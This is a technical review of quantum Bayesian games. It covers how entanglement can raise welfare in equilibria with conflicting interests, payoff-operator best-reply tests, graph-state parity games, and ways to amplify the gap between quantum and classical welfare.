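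The highest possible welfare depends on what the planner knows. A planner who sees all the types can reach 7/4, which gives a price of anarchy of $21/8$ and a price of stability of $21/16$. A planner who can only assign each player a function from types to answers can reach 4/3, which lowers the two prices to 2 and 1. A paper that quotes either price for a Bayesian game therefore has to specify which planner it assumes. Ashlagi and colleagues also warn that in some classes of games the price of anarchy is bounded when outcomes are measured in costs but unbounded when they are measured in payoffs.

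### Which equilibrium will the players choose?

Nearly all claims of quantum advantage compare the best quantum equilibrium with the best classical one. In quantum games, the choice between comparing best and worst outcomes, which Ashlagi and colleagues call "a matter of taste", determines whether entanglement can show an advantage. Because $\mathrm{Corr}(G)\subseteq Q(G)$, the best quantum equilibrium is at least as good as the best classical one, but the worst quantum equilibrium is never better than the worst classical one. In the parity game with $v_0=1$ and $v_1=2$, for example, the worst equilibrium has a payoff of 2/3 with or without entanglement.

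A higher maximum shows what the players could sustain if they all expected each other to follow the same plan, but not that they would arrive at that plan. Whoever distributes the particles can also announce the measurements, which gives the players a reason to expect each other to use them, but an organiser can announce the best classical equilibrium just as easily. The classical plan has an extra difficulty in the parity game when $v_1>v_0$, because its roles are unequal. Each player would rather be one of the two who always answer 1 than the one who repeats their type, so without a lottery or an organiser they still have to settle who takes the worse role.

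## Building and checking a quantum equilibrium for two players with opposed interests

To beat the classical limit, players need a quantum strategy with a higher payoff that nobody wants to abandon. In a common-interest game, the strategy with the highest payoff is automatically stable. If the players want different outcomes, each player's measurements must be checked separately, because a change that lowers the total payoff may still benefit the player who makes it.

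### Payoffs as Bell expressions

*Correlated Equilibria of Classical Strategic Games with Quantum Signals* (La Mura, 2003) gives an early example. Two players each have one of three equally likely types and say yes or no. If their answers match, each earns 9 when their types differ and loses 900 when their types are the same. If their answers differ, they earn nothing. To avoid the loss of 900, classical players must follow exactly opposite plans, and their answers then match on at most four of the nine type pairs, for an expected payoff of at most 4 each.

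Players can share a singlet, a pair of entangled particles that always give opposite results when measured along the same axis. Each player measures along an axis determined by their type. With the three axes 120° apart in a plane, players of different types match with probability 3/4, so each expects a payoff of $\tfrac69\times\tfrac34\times9=4.5$. La Mura describes the axes as orthogonal, but with orthogonal axes these players would match only half the time and each would expect 3, less than the classical 4.

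Brunner and Linden (2012), in *Bell nonlocality and Bayesian game theory*, generalized the connection with Bell inequalities. Like social welfare, each player's expected payoff and any weighted sum of payoffs have the form of a Bell expression, so some Bell inequality limits what players can achieve with shared randomness.

In one example, two companies with equal payoffs decide whether to bid for land without knowing each other's costs or market. The best classical payoff is 3/2 each, and a singlet raises it to about 1.536. A suitable partly entangled state gives each company more than 1.55, although Brunner and Linden say that the singlet's score is the best possible. The singlet strategy is still an equilibrium, because neither company can do better by changing only its own strategy while they share the singlet.

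Another of their examples splits the CHSH game between the players. A win is worth 4 and a loss −4, but only Alice is paid when her type is 0, and only Bob when her type is 1. Classically, the players' expected payoffs add up to at most 2. With the usual CHSH measurements, each player gets $\sqrt2$, for a total of about 2.83. But this is not an equilibrium, because Bob can raise his payoff to 2. He is paid only in rounds where Alice measures $X$, so he can measure $X$ too, match her result every time, and reverse his answer when his type is 1.

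### CHSH crossed with the Battle of the Sexes

Pappa and colleagues found a game in which the CHSH strategy remains an equilibrium even though the players' interests conflict. The game has the same types and winning condition as the CHSH game. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

| Answers $a_1a_2$ | Types 00, 01 or 10 | Types 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| 01 | 0, 0 | 3/4, 3/4 |
| 10 | 0, 0 | 3/4, 3/4 |
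| 11 | 1/2, 1 | 0, 0 |

When the answers should agree, Alice prefers two 0s and Bob prefers two 1s, like the ballet and the theatre. The two payoffs add up to 3/2 in every winning cell and to 0 in every losing one. The total is therefore

$$\langle u_A\rangle+\langle u_B\rangle=\tfrac32\,p_{\text{win}},$$

where $p_{\text{win}}$ is the probability of winning CHSH. It is at most $\tfrac32\times\tfrac34=\tfrac98$ with shared randomness and at most $\tfrac32\times0.854\approx1.28$ with entanglement.

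There are three pure classical equilibria. If Alice always answers 0 and Bob copies his type, she expects 11/16 and he expects 7/16. If Alice gives the opposite of her type and Bob always answers 1, the payoffs swap. In the fair equilibrium, Alice copies her type, Bob gives the opposite of his, and each expects 9/16. Auletta and colleagues also list the payoffs (3/4, 3/8) as an equilibrium, but these require both players always to answer 0. Bob would deviate when his type is 1, since answering 0 then earns him 1/4 on average and answering 1 earns him 3/8.

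With $|\phi^+\rangle$ and the usual CHSH measurements, the two winning answer pairs are equally likely for every combination of types. Each player's average payoff in a win is then 3/4, so each expects $\tfrac34\cos^2(\pi/8)\approx0.640$. This is more than 0.5625, the most each player can get in a fair classical equilibrium, where the total is limited to 9/8. But the better-off player in an unfair classical equilibrium gets 0.6875 and would get less in the quantum one.

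### Testing every measurement at once

Suppose Alice's type is 0 and her particle gives the result −1, so she answers 1 under the plan. Bob's answer is then 1 with probability 0.854. Following the plan earns her $0.854\times\tfrac12\approx0.43$ on average, while switching to her preferred answer earns $0.146\times1\approx0.15$, so she has no reason to change her answer after the measurement. She might still gain by choosing one of the infinitely many other possible measurements.

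A general test handles them all together. Fix the shared state $\rho$, the other players' measurements, and one type $t_i$ of player $i$. For each action $a_i$, form the *payoff operator*

$$G_{a_i}=\sum_{t_{-i},\,a_{-i}}\Pi(t)\,u_i(t,a)\,\mathrm{Tr}_{-i}\Big[\rho\Big(\mathbb 1\otimes\bigotimes_{j\ne i}M^{t_j}_{a_j}\Big)\Big].$$

The partial trace $\mathrm{Tr}_{-i}$ sums over the other players' systems and leaves a matrix on player $i$'s own system. If player $i$ uses the measurement $N$, this type contributes $\sum_a\mathrm{Tr}(N_aG_a)$ to the expected payoff. The best reply is therefore the solution of a semidefinite program:

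$$\text{maximise }\sum_a\mathrm{Tr}(N_aG_a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad N_a\succeq0,\quad\sum_aN_a=\mathbb 1,$$

where $\succeq0$ means "has no negative eigenvalues". Each type of each player has its own program, so the game of Pappa and colleagues requires four.

Physicists know this as the problem of telling quantum states apart. Somebody prepares one of several states $\rho_a$ with known probabilities $p_a$, and an observer has to guess which one was prepared. With $G_a=p_a\rho_a$, the sum above is the probability of a correct guess. If some payoffs are negative, the payoff operators can have negative eigenvalues, but adding the same matrix to every $G_a$ changes the value of every measurement by the same amount, so the best measurement stays the same.

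In the 1970s, Alexander Holevo and, separately, Horace Yuen, Robert Kennedy and Melvin Lax found the condition for an optimal measurement. To test the current measurement $M$, compute

$$K=\sum_aM_aG_a.$$

The measurement is optimal exactly when $K$ is Hermitian (equal to its own conjugate transpose) and $K-G_a\succeq0$ for every action $a$. It is easy to see why this is sufficient. For any other measurement $N$,

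$$\sum_a\mathrm{Tr}(N_aG_a)\le\sum_a\mathrm{Tr}(N_aK)=\mathrm{Tr}\,K=\sum_a\mathrm{Tr}(M_aG_a).$$

With only two actions, the test is simpler still. Since $N_1=\mathbb 1-N_0$, the payoff equals $\mathrm{Tr}\,G_1+\mathrm{Tr}\,N_0D$, where $D=G_0-G_1$. The player should answer 0 on the eigenvectors of $D$ with positive eigenvalues and 1 on those with negative eigenvalues. On a qubit, $D$ has the form $c\,\mathbb 1+vA$, where $A$ is an observable with eigenvalues $\pm1$ and $v\ge0$. The best reply is to measure $A$ if $|c|<v$, and to ignore the qubit and always give the same answer if $|c|>v$.

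### Alice's best reply by hand

Bob measures $B_0=(Z+X)/\sqrt2$ for type 0 and $B_1=(Z-X)/\sqrt2$ for type 1. His matrix for the answer $b$ is $\tfrac12(\mathbb 1+(-1)^bB_{t_2})$. For the state $|\phi^+\rangle$, the partial trace over his qubit gives half this matrix, acting on Alice's qubit. Each combination of types has probability 1/4, so Alice's payoff operators all have a common factor of 1/8.

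If Alice has type 0, equal answers win whatever Bob's type. Answering 0 pays 1 when Bob answers 0, and answering 1 pays 1/2 when he answers 1. Adding over Bob's two types gives

$$8G_0=\mathbb 1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}Z,\qquad 8G_1=\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb 1-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}Z\Big),\qquad 8D=\tfrac12\mathbb 1+\tfrac{3}{2\sqrt2}Z\approx\tfrac12\mathbb 1+1.06\,Z.$$

The eigenvalues of $8D$, about 1.56 and −0.56, have opposite signs, so the best measurement is $Z$, which Alice already uses. The general condition confirms this. In the basis $|0\rangle,|1\rangle$, the diagonal of $8K$ is (1.71, 0.85), and each entry is at least as large as the corresponding diagonal entry of $8G_0$ (1.71, 0.29) and $8G_1$ (0.15, 0.85).

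If Alice has type 1, her answer should agree with Bob's when he has type 0 and differ from it when he has type 1. The same calculation gives

$$8D=\tfrac14\mathbb 1+\tfrac34(B_0-B_1)=\tfrac14\mathbb 1+\tfrac{3}{2\sqrt2}X\approx\tfrac14\mathbb 1+1.06\,X,$$

so her best measurement is $X$, again the one in the CHSH strategy.

Alice's preference for the answer 0 appears only in the terms $\tfrac12\mathbb 1$ and $\tfrac14\mathbb 1$. These terms make the answer 0 more valuable but do not favour any measurement direction, and they are too small to make her ignore the qubit. Bob's difference operators have the same form, with $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac14$ in place of Alice's positive coefficients and his own observables in place of hers. Neither player gains by deviating, so the strategy is a quantum equilibrium. Pappa and colleagues reached this conclusion by solving the semidefinite programs numerically.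 They also played the game with entangled photons.

Rai and Paul (2017) proved it analytically in *Strong quantum solutions in conflicting-interest Bayesian games* by writing an arbitrary qubit measurement in terms of four real numbers and maximising over them.

A strong enough conflict would break the equilibrium. Suppose winning with equal answers gives $\tfrac34+d$ to the player who gets their preferred answer and $\tfrac34-d$ to the other. The game above has $d=\tfrac14$. Alice's operators become $2d\,\mathbb 1+1.06Z$ and $d\,\mathbb 1+1.06X$, so the CHSH measurements remain best replies until $d$ reaches $3/(4\sqrt2)\approx0.53$, where the preferred outcome is worth 1.28 and the other 0.22. Beyond that point, Alice would always answer 0 when her type is 0.

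### Does entanglement remove the conflict?

The quantum equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs, so one might hope that entanglement turns opposed interests into common ones. Bolonek-Lasoń (2017), in *Examining the effect of quantum strategies on symmetric conflicting interest games*, constructed a large family of games in which this appears to happen. Ten payoffs can vary, subject to some inequalities, and the players' total payoff always depends only on the CHSH expression. Each game has unfair classical equilibria that reach the classical limit. With one further condition on the payoffs, players who share $|\phi^+\rangle$ always get equal payoffs, and Bolonek-Lasoń concludes that only fair equilibria remain.

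This conclusion depends on Bolonek-Lasoń's restriction that players can only measure their qubits along some direction, which makes each answer on its own a fair coin flip. If the rules also let a player ignore the qubit and always answer 0, the unfair equilibria return. In the game of Pappa and colleagues, for example, if Bob ignores his qubit and answers with his type, Alice learns nothing from her qubit and still does best by always answering 0. Entanglement adds a fair equilibrium with a higher total payoff, but the players may still disagree about which equilibrium to choose.

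Rai and Paul claim a stronger result for some games in a family with a parameter $\epsilon$, in which Bob has an advantage. In these games, they claim, entanglement gives each player more than their own favourite classical equilibrium. The payoffs in each winning cell still add up to 3/2, and at $\epsilon=0$ the game is that of Pappa and colleagues. With the CHSH strategy, Alice expects $0.427\,(\tfrac32-\epsilon)$ and Bob $0.427\,(\tfrac32+\epsilon)$. Rai and Paul say that when $\epsilon$ is between about 0.34 and 0.47, each amount exceeds the most that player could get in any classical correlated equilibrium.

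The claim rests on a lemma that is false. It states that Bob never copies his type in a classical correlated equilibrium if $\epsilon$ is between 1/4 and 1/2. Take $\epsilon=2/5$, one of the values that Rai and Paul recommend, and let an adviser choose among three plans:

| Probability | Alice | Bob | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | always 0 | copy type | 0.4875 | 0.6375 |
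| 0.09 | opposite of type | copy type | 0.4625 | 0.6625 |
| 0.01 | opposite of type | always 1 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

If Bob knew that Alice would always answer 0, he would do the same and earn 0.675. But when the adviser tells him to copy his type, there is a one in eleven chance that Alice is giving the opposite of hers. Copying then earns him 0.640 on average, compared with 0.634 for always answering 0. The other instructions are also worth following, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Alice expects about 0.485, more than the 0.469 she gets with entanglement. Similar mixtures work throughout the range of $\epsilon$ that Rai and Paul give, so their games do not show the stronger advantage.

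### Situ's three games

Situ (2015), in *Two-player conflicting interest Bayesian games and Bell nonlocality*, responded to a call by Pappa and colleagues for more examples. In all three games, the players' total payoff is proportional to the expression in the Bell inequality, apart from a constant in some cases, although neither player's individual payoff is. The figures below are total payoffs, which are twice the social welfare.

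| Game | Types and answers per player | Classical limit | Entangled strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 types, 2 answers | 3/2 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2 types, 3 answers | 9/4 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 3 types, 2 answers | 2/3 | 0.87 |

Situ splits each quantum total equally between the players but does not test whether the strategies are equilibria.

The first game is equivalent to the game of Pappa and colleagues. One becomes the other if we reverse the meaning of each player's answers for their second type, double all payoffs, and subtract 3/2 from each player's payoff whenever both have their second type. These changes don't affect either player's incentives, so the quantum strategy is an equilibrium here too.

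The third game extends the CHSH rule to a chain of six measurements, three for each player. Neighbouring measurements in the chain should agree, and the first and last should differ. Each difference operator is again a multiple of $\mathbb 1$ plus a multiple of an observable. Up to a common factor, the coefficient of the observable is about 2.6 and that of $\mathbb 1$ is at most 1 in size, so the strategy passes the test.

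The game with three answers narrowly fails this check. Its players share a pair of maximally entangled three-level systems, and the standard measurements for the underlying Bell inequality are best replies if every winning answer pays the same. In Situ's game, Alice earns 2, 3/2 or 1 on three of the four type combinations, depending on which answer she wins with. These unequal payoffs make $K$ non-Hermitian, so she can gain about 0.001 on a payoff of 1.244 by tilting her measurement slightly towards the answers that pay more. A nearby pair of measurements might be stable, but Situ does not give one.

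### Which Bell inequalities have a conflicting-interest version?

Pappa and colleagues left open whether every Bell inequality has a corresponding conflicting-interest game that preserves the full quantum advantage. Making a common-interest game is easy, because the organiser can give both players payoffs based on the inequality's coefficients. *On the relation between Bell inequalities and nonlocal games* (2007) gives a method for producing win-or-lose games, but it works only for inequalities of a particular form.

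For one large class of Bell inequalities, the best-reply test succeeds. These inequalities correspond to two-player common-interest games with two answers, any number of types and any prior, in which winning depends only on whether the answers are equal. Tsirelson showed that the players can reach the best quantum value with a maximally entangled state while each answer on its own is a fair coin flip. A conflict can then be added on the questions that require equal answers. If both players win by answering 0, Bob transfers a small amount $d$ to Alice, and if they win by answering 1, Alice transfers $d$ to Bob. The total payoff stays the same, and each difference operator changes only by a multiple of $\mathbb 1$. For small enough $d$, the original measurements are still best replies, provided that for every type the choice of measurement affects the chance of winning. If no question requires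 equal answers, swapping Bob's two answers creates some that do.

Situ's second game shows why this argument does not extend directly to three answers. With three answers, even the slightest difference between payoffs can change the best direction of measurement.

Koniorczyk, Bodor and Pintér (2020), in *Ex ante versus ex post equilibria in classical Bayesian games*, start from a correlation instead of an inequality, picking a corner of the no-signalling polytope that shared randomness cannot produce, such as the PR box. They then choose payoffs that meet two conditions. For each pair of types, the players would follow the box's advice even if they knew each other's types, and the classical maximum is lower than the box's value. A quantum advantage is then likely but not guaranteed, because quantum correlations lie between the classical ones and the box.

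According to Koniorczyk and colleagues, this method can produce every two-player game with a quantum advantage that they knew of, including the one by Pappa and colleagues. They also found an exception, based on a Bell inequality by Tamás Vértesi and Erika Bene in which one of Alice's three measurements has three outcomes. The best no-signalling advice for that game would no longer be stable if the players learned each other's types. Koniorczyk and colleagues wrote that there was still no systematic way to turn a given Bell inequality into such a game.

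Wang and colleagues have since given a method for inequalities with independent questions, but it changes the types and actions. It generalises their version of CHSH, in which Bob tries to guess the question $x$ that Alice announces. They scale the guessing game so that either player can make its expected value zero, Alice by choosing $x$ with the original probabilities and Bob by guessing it with them. The quantum strategy then has the same welfare as in the original game. If the original is a pseudo-telepathy game, high enough stakes bring the best classical welfare as close as desired to the original classical limit, or below it.

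Bob's equilibrium condition holds whenever his measurements were best replies in the original game. Alice's condition can fail, because after seeing her advice she might prefer to announce a different question or answer. In a pseudo-telepathy game, following the advice always wins, so she cannot gain by deviating. In CHSH, following the advice wins with probability 0.854. Changing only her answer lowers this to 0.146, and changing the question lowers it to 1/2, whichever answer she gives. For other Bell inequalities, Alice's condition needs a case-by-case check.

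## Building quantum equilibria for three or more players

Turning a two-player Bell inequality into a game with conflicting interests takes some trial and error, because the new payoffs may break the equilibrium. For three or more players, Groisman and colleagues found a method that produces many such games. They start from a common-interest game that entangled players always win and make each winner's payoff depend on their own answer, as in the three-player parity game. Auletta and colleagues had asked whether every common-interest game has a conflicting-interest version, and how far quantum welfare can exceed classical welfare. Groisman and colleagues use their method to answer the first question for one large family of games, and answer the second with two ways of amplifying the advantage.

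### From a graph to a winning strategy

Draw a graph with one vertex for each player. To prepare the corresponding *graph state*, put one qubit per vertex in the state $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. Then, for every edge, apply an operation that reverses the sign of all terms in which both of its qubits are 1. The result is

$$|G\rangle=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2^n}}\sum_{y}(-1)^{e(y)}|y\rangle,$$

where $y$ runs over all strings of $n$ bits and $e(y)$ counts the edges between players whose bit in $y$ is 1. For three players joined in a triangle, this gives

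$$|G\rangle=\frac{|000\rangle+|100\rangle+|010\rangle+|001\rangle-|110\rangle-|101\rangle-|011\rangle-|111\rangle}{\sqrt8}.$$

Each player receives one qubit, measures $Z$ for type 0 or $X$ for type 1, and answers with the result.

Anshu, Høyer and colleagues (2016), in *Contextuality in multipartite pseudo-telepathy graph games*, trace the success of this strategy to one property of graph states. Applying $X$ to a player's qubit has the same effect as applying $Z$ to the qubits of all that player's neighbours:

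$$X_u|G\rangle=\Big(\prod_{w\in N(u)}Z_w\Big)|G\rangle,$$

where $N(u)$ is the set of neighbours of player $u$. The reason is that $X$ flips $u$'s bit, which adds or removes an edge for every neighbour whose bit is 1. The sign therefore changes once for each of these neighbours, and applying $Z$ to the neighbours changes it in the same way.

The product of $X_u$ and the neighbours' $Z$ operators therefore leaves $|G\rangle$ unchanged. Physicists call such an operator a *stabiliser* of the state. If the players measure the factors of a stabiliser, their results always multiply to $+1$, so an even number of them answer 1. If a product of observables instead reverses the sign of the state, the results multiply to $-1$ and an odd number of players answer 1.

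The triangle has the stabilisers $X\otimes Z\otimes Z$, $Z\otimes X\otimes Z$ and $Z\otimes Z\otimes X$. They are exactly what the players measure for the types 100, 010 and 001, and each guarantees an even sum. To find the parity for 111, multiply the three stabilisers qubit by qubit. Because $XZ=-ZX$, the three factors are

$$XZZ=X,\qquad ZXZ=-X,\qquad ZZX=X,$$

so $X\otimes X\otimes X$ reverses the sign of $|G\rangle$, and the sum for 111 is always odd. These are the four winning conditions of the parity game. The minus sign comes from two measurements that don't commute. Fixed answers have no equivalent of it, which is why they always fail on at least one question.

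The same calculation works for any graph. Let $D$ be a set of players, each with an even number of neighbours in $D$. The product of their stabilisers has $X$ for every player in $D$ and $Z$ for every player outside $D$ with an odd number of neighbours in $D$. If these players have the matching types, the sum of their answers has the same parity as the number of edges inside $D$. The whole triangle has 3 edges, so the sum is odd.

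Anshu and colleagues report that the game has a quantum advantage if and only if its graph contains a cycle of odd length. To see why other graphs give no advantage, suppose each player receives a random bit and learns the sum of the neighbours' bits. Players with type 0 answer with their own bit, and players with type 1 answer with the neighbours' sum. When the relevant answers are added, every random bit cancels, so the total is always even. The game requires an odd sum only if the graph contains an odd cycle, so without one these classical players always win. The smallest odd rings are the triangle and the ring of five players.

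### Solving the parity game

Anshu and colleagues also prove that all winning answers to a question are equally likely. In the parity game, each of the four winning answers has probability 1/4, so every player answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time. As the players always win, each expects

$$\frac{v_0+v_1}{2}.$$

The payoff-operator test shows that this is a quantum equilibrium. Suppose that player 1 has type 0. The types are then 010 or 001, and in both cases $Z$ on player 1's qubit is a factor of the relevant stabiliser. If the other two answers make 0 the winning answer, player 1's qubit is in the state $|0\rangle$. If they make 1 the winning answer, it is in the state $|1\rangle$. Each happens half the time, so, up to a common factor, the difference between the payoff operators is

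$$D=v_0|0\rangle\langle0|-v_1|1\rangle\langle1|.$$

Its eigenvalues are $v_0$ and $-v_1$. Player 1 should therefore measure $Z$, answering 0 on $|0\rangle$ and 1 on $|1\rangle$. For type 1, the two possible states are the eigenstates of $X$, so by the same argument Player 1 should measure $X$. Because the two states are orthogonal, one measurement identifies the winning answer with certainty. A player who prefers one answer can't give it more often without losing, so the strategy is an equilibrium for all positive $v_0$ and $v_1$.

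That doesn't make it the best equilibrium for all payoffs. The classical limit is $(2v_0+7v_1)/12$ when $v_0\le v_1$ and $3v_0/4$ when $v_0\ge v_1$. Comparing these with $(v_0+v_1)/2$ shows that the quantum strategy gives higher welfare exactly when

$$\frac14<\frac{v_0}{v_1}<2.$$

| $v_0$ | $v_1$ | Best classical welfare | Always-winning quantum strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.08 | 3.00 |
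| 1 | 4 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

Beyond these limits, the answer with the higher payoff is worth so much that classical players gain by losing on one question in four to give that answer more often. Entangled players can make a similar trade. Abbott and colleagues found quantum equilibria in which players lose some rounds but have a higher average payoff than in the equilibrium where they always win.

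The triangle belongs to a family in which every player is a neighbour of every other. In these games, all answers count in every question, so the always-winning strategy is an equilibrium whatever the two payoffs. Take an odd number $n$ of players and let all type combinations with an odd number of 1s be equally likely. Classical players then win with probability at most

$$\frac12+2^{-(n+1)/2},$$

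which is 3/4 for three players and 5/8 for five. If $v_0=v_1$, the ratio of quantum to classical welfare therefore grows with the number of players, but it never reaches 2.

### Players whose answers do not count

Groisman and colleagues call a player *involved* if their answer counts towards the required sum. In the five-player ring game described earlier, all five players are involved when everybody has type 1. Otherwise, only one player has type 1, and only that player and their two neighbours are involved. Uninvolved players can't affect whether the group wins, but their payoffs still depend on their answers.

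This creates a new temptation. Suppose that $v_1>v_0$ and that a player's measurement gives 0. Answering 0 is certain to earn $v_0$. Answering 1 earns nothing if the player is involved, because it makes the parity wrong, but earns $v_1$ otherwise. If players of this type are involved with probability $p$, obeying is at least as good when

$$v_0\ge(1-p)v_1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{v_0}{v_1}\ge1-p.$$

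The condition has to hold for every player and every type, so it is enough to check the smallest $p$. The measurement result is a fair coin flip whatever the other players' types are, so it doesn't affect $p$.

Groisman and colleagues derive this condition for players who can only change their answers. It also covers players who hold the qubits and can choose any measurement. Let $\Pi_0$ and $\Pi_1$ be the projectors for the two results of the prescribed measurement. Up to a common factor, the difference between the payoff operators is

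$$D=\big[v_0-(1-p)v_1\big]\Pi_0-\big[v_1-(1-p)v_0\big]\Pi_1.$$

The prescribed measurement is a best reply as long as neither bracket is negative. The first bracket gives the condition above, and the second gives the symmetric condition for $v_0>v_1$.

In this ring game, a player with type 1 is always involved. A player with type 0 knows that one of the other four has type 1, and two of those four are neighbours, so $p=1/2$. The quantum strategy is therefore an equilibrium if $1/2\le v_0/v_1\le2$.

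In a second version, Groisman and colleagues also give type 1 to one of the two uninvolved players. Both types are then equally likely, and having type 1 no longer proves that a player is involved. A player of either type is now involved with probability 2/3, and the threshold falls to 1/3.

The lower threshold, which Groisman and colleagues present as a benefit, adds no range in which this strategy beats the classical players. For $v_0/v_1$ between 1/3 and 1, the best classical equilibrium of the second version has welfare $(v_0+4v_1)/6$, which exceeds the quantum strategy's $(v_0+v_1)/2$ whenever $v_0/v_1$ is below 1/2. When $v_0>v_1$, classical players who always answer 0 get $5v_0/6$, which exceeds the quantum welfare once $v_0/v_1$ is above 3/2. In both versions, the always-winning strategy therefore has an advantage only when $v_0/v_1$ is between 1/2 and 3/2. This range is narrower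 than in the triangle game, partly because classical players on the ring lose only one question in six.

With $v_0=2/3$ and $v_1=1$, the quantum welfare is $5/6\approx0.83$ in both versions. Groisman and colleagues give the best classical welfare from pure equilibria as 0.77 for the first version and 0.78 for the second. Shared randomness slightly improves the first figure, as shown earlier, but not the second, because no fixed profile does better than $7/9\approx0.778$, even if stability is ignored. Adding five questions in which two non-neighbouring players have type 1, and making the question 11111 three times as likely as each of the others, lowers the classical figure to 0.72 but leaves the quantum figure at 0.83.

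### Making the gap larger

A difference of 0.06 is small, and Groisman and colleagues describe two ways to increase it. The first is to punish wrong answers. If the group loses, each player who answered 0 pays $Nv_0$ and each player who answered 1 pays $Nv_1$, where $N$ sets the size of the penalty. Entangled players never lose, so their welfare stays at $(v_0+v_1)/2$. The penalty also makes their strategy more stable, because a player who disobeys while involved now loses money. In the second ring game, the strategy is an equilibrium for all positive $v_0$ and $v_1$ when $N$ is at least 1/2.

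Classical players can't avoid the penalty, as every fixed profile loses at least one of the six questions. Groisman and colleagues find that only two pure equilibria survive in the second ring game if $N>3v_1$. In fact, $N>2$ is enough when $v_0/v_1$ lies between 1/3 and 1. In one of them everybody always answers 0, and in the other everybody answers the opposite of their type. Both lose only when all five have type 1, and everyone then answers 0, which carries the smaller penalty. The second equilibrium is the better one, with welfare

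$$\frac{2v_0+3v_1-Nv_0}{6}.$$

With $v_0=2/3$, $v_1=1$ and $N=4$, this is about 0.28, compared with 0.83 for entangled players. For $N\ge 4$, no fixed profile has higher welfare, so shared randomness can't raise it either.

The gap between quantum and classical welfare is then $(1+N)v_0/6$, which grows without limit as $N$ increases. But the payoffs now range from $-Nv_1$ to $v_1$, a span of $(1+N)v_1$. As a share of that span, the gap is $v_0/(6v_1)$, or 1/9 in the example, however large the penalty. This is double the share without a penalty, 1/18.

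The other method keeps the payoffs between 0 and $v_1$. In it, $k$ separate groups of five play the ring game at the same time, with independently drawn types, and players receive nothing unless every group wins. Entangled groups always win, so each player still expects $(v_0+v_1)/2$. A classical group wins with probability at most 5/6. A classical player's expected payoff is therefore their single-group payoff multiplied by the probability that the other $k-1$ groups also win, so the best classical welfare is multiplied by $(5/6)^{k-1}$. Groisman and colleagues print the factor as $(5/6)^k$, which can't be right for a single group but doesn't change the rate of decline.

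| Groups | Players | Best classical welfare | Quantum welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.778 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.375 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.151 | 0.833 |
| 26 | 130 | 0.008 | 0.833 |

The table uses the second ring game with $v_0=2/3$ and $v_1=1$. To push the ratio of classical to quantum welfare below a small $\varepsilon$, the organiser needs a number of players proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A ratio below 1% requires 130 players in groups of five. Groups of three playing the parity game would need only 51 players, because they lose one question in four instead of one in six.

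These constructions prove that no universal limit exists on the ratio of quantum to classical welfare, even in games with conflicting interests, bounded payoffs, and only two types and two answers per player. They give much less indication of how large an advantage to expect in a game that wasn't designed to produce one. The large ratios come mostly from the all-or-nothing rule. If classical groups have any fixed chance of failing and entangled ones have none, requiring enough groups to succeed together will make the ratio as large as desired. Few real situations would deny one group its payoff because an otherwise unconnected group gave a wrong answer. Groisman and colleagues suggest that an advice provider could use quantum correlations to route traffic, but they don't supply a payoff table for such a case.

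Both methods also magnify the effect of mistakes by the entangled players, and Brassard and colleagues point out that these players will inevitably lose a few rounds in practice. With a penalty of $N=4$, losing a round reduces a player's payoff by five times as much as it would without the penalty. If each of 26 groups wins 98% of the time, all of them win together only 59% of the time, so the entangled players would receive nothing in about two rounds out of five, though classical players would still do far worse.

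### Payoffs guaranteed in every round

The always-winning strategy raises the average payoff and guarantees every player at least the smaller of $v_0$ and $v_1$. Classical players can't guarantee themselves anything above zero, because every fixed plan has a combination of types for which the whole group loses. The entangled players' expected payoff is the same for every combination of types, so it doesn't depend on how likely each combination is. In the ring games, those probabilities matter only for stability, since they determine how often a player is involved.

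Abbott and colleagues found equilibria with higher average payoffs, but in these the players sometimes lose and their payoffs vary more from round to round. The choice between these equilibria and the always-winning strategy therefore depends on how much the players value certainty.

*Zero-Error Nash Equilibrium* considers the ordinary game, without private information, that the payoffs form once everyone's type is fixed. It requires the players' joint action to be, with certainty, a Nash equilibrium of that game for every combination of types. The usual requirement for Bayesian games is instead that no player can gain on average, over what they don't know, by changing strategy. The name comes from Claude Shannon's theory of zero-error communication, which allows no mistakes, however rare.

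The main example is a version of the magic square game. Alice's type selects one of three rows and Bob's selects one of three columns. Each player has four actions, one for each way of filling in three cells with the correct parity, and both earn 1 if they agree on the cell where the row and column cross. For every pair of types, 8 of the 16 joint actions succeed. Players who share two entangled pairs of qubits can succeed for all nine pairs of types. Classical players must fail for at least one, so their error rate is at least 1/9 if the pairs of types are equally likely.

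This advantage survives moderate noise. Suppose that noise replaces the shared state by a completely random one with probability $\epsilon_s$, and each player's result by a random one with probability $\epsilon_m$. Random answers agree half the time, so the error rate is

$$\frac12\Big[1-(1-\epsilon_s)(1-\epsilon_m)^2\Big].$$

It stays below 1/9 as long as the expression in square brackets is below 2/9. This allows up to 22% noise in the state if the measurements are perfect, or up to about 12% noise in each measurement if the state is perfect.

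A three-player example closely resembles the parity game, except that all eight combinations of types can occur, and for four of them the players succeed whatever they answer. The players share three entangled qubits and measure $X$ for one type and the third Pauli matrix, $Y$, for the other.

The smallest example has two players with two types and two actions each, but it needs a stronger requirement. Every successful joint action must occur with some positive probability, in addition to the ban on failures. The table lists the joint actions that succeed:

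| | Bob's type 1 | Bob's type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's type 1 | all four | 11, 21, 22 |
| Alice's type 2 | 11, 12, 22 | 12, 21, 22 |

Suppose both players follow fixed plans that choose action 1 when both have type 1. To avoid failure, each must then also choose 1 when they have type 2. But the joint action 11 fails when both have type 2, so classical players who never fail can never produce 11 when both have type 1. Players who share any pure entangled state of two qubits, except a maximally entangled one, can meet the full requirement. This does not raise welfare, because players who always choose action 2 also never fail, and they earn the maximum without sharing anything.

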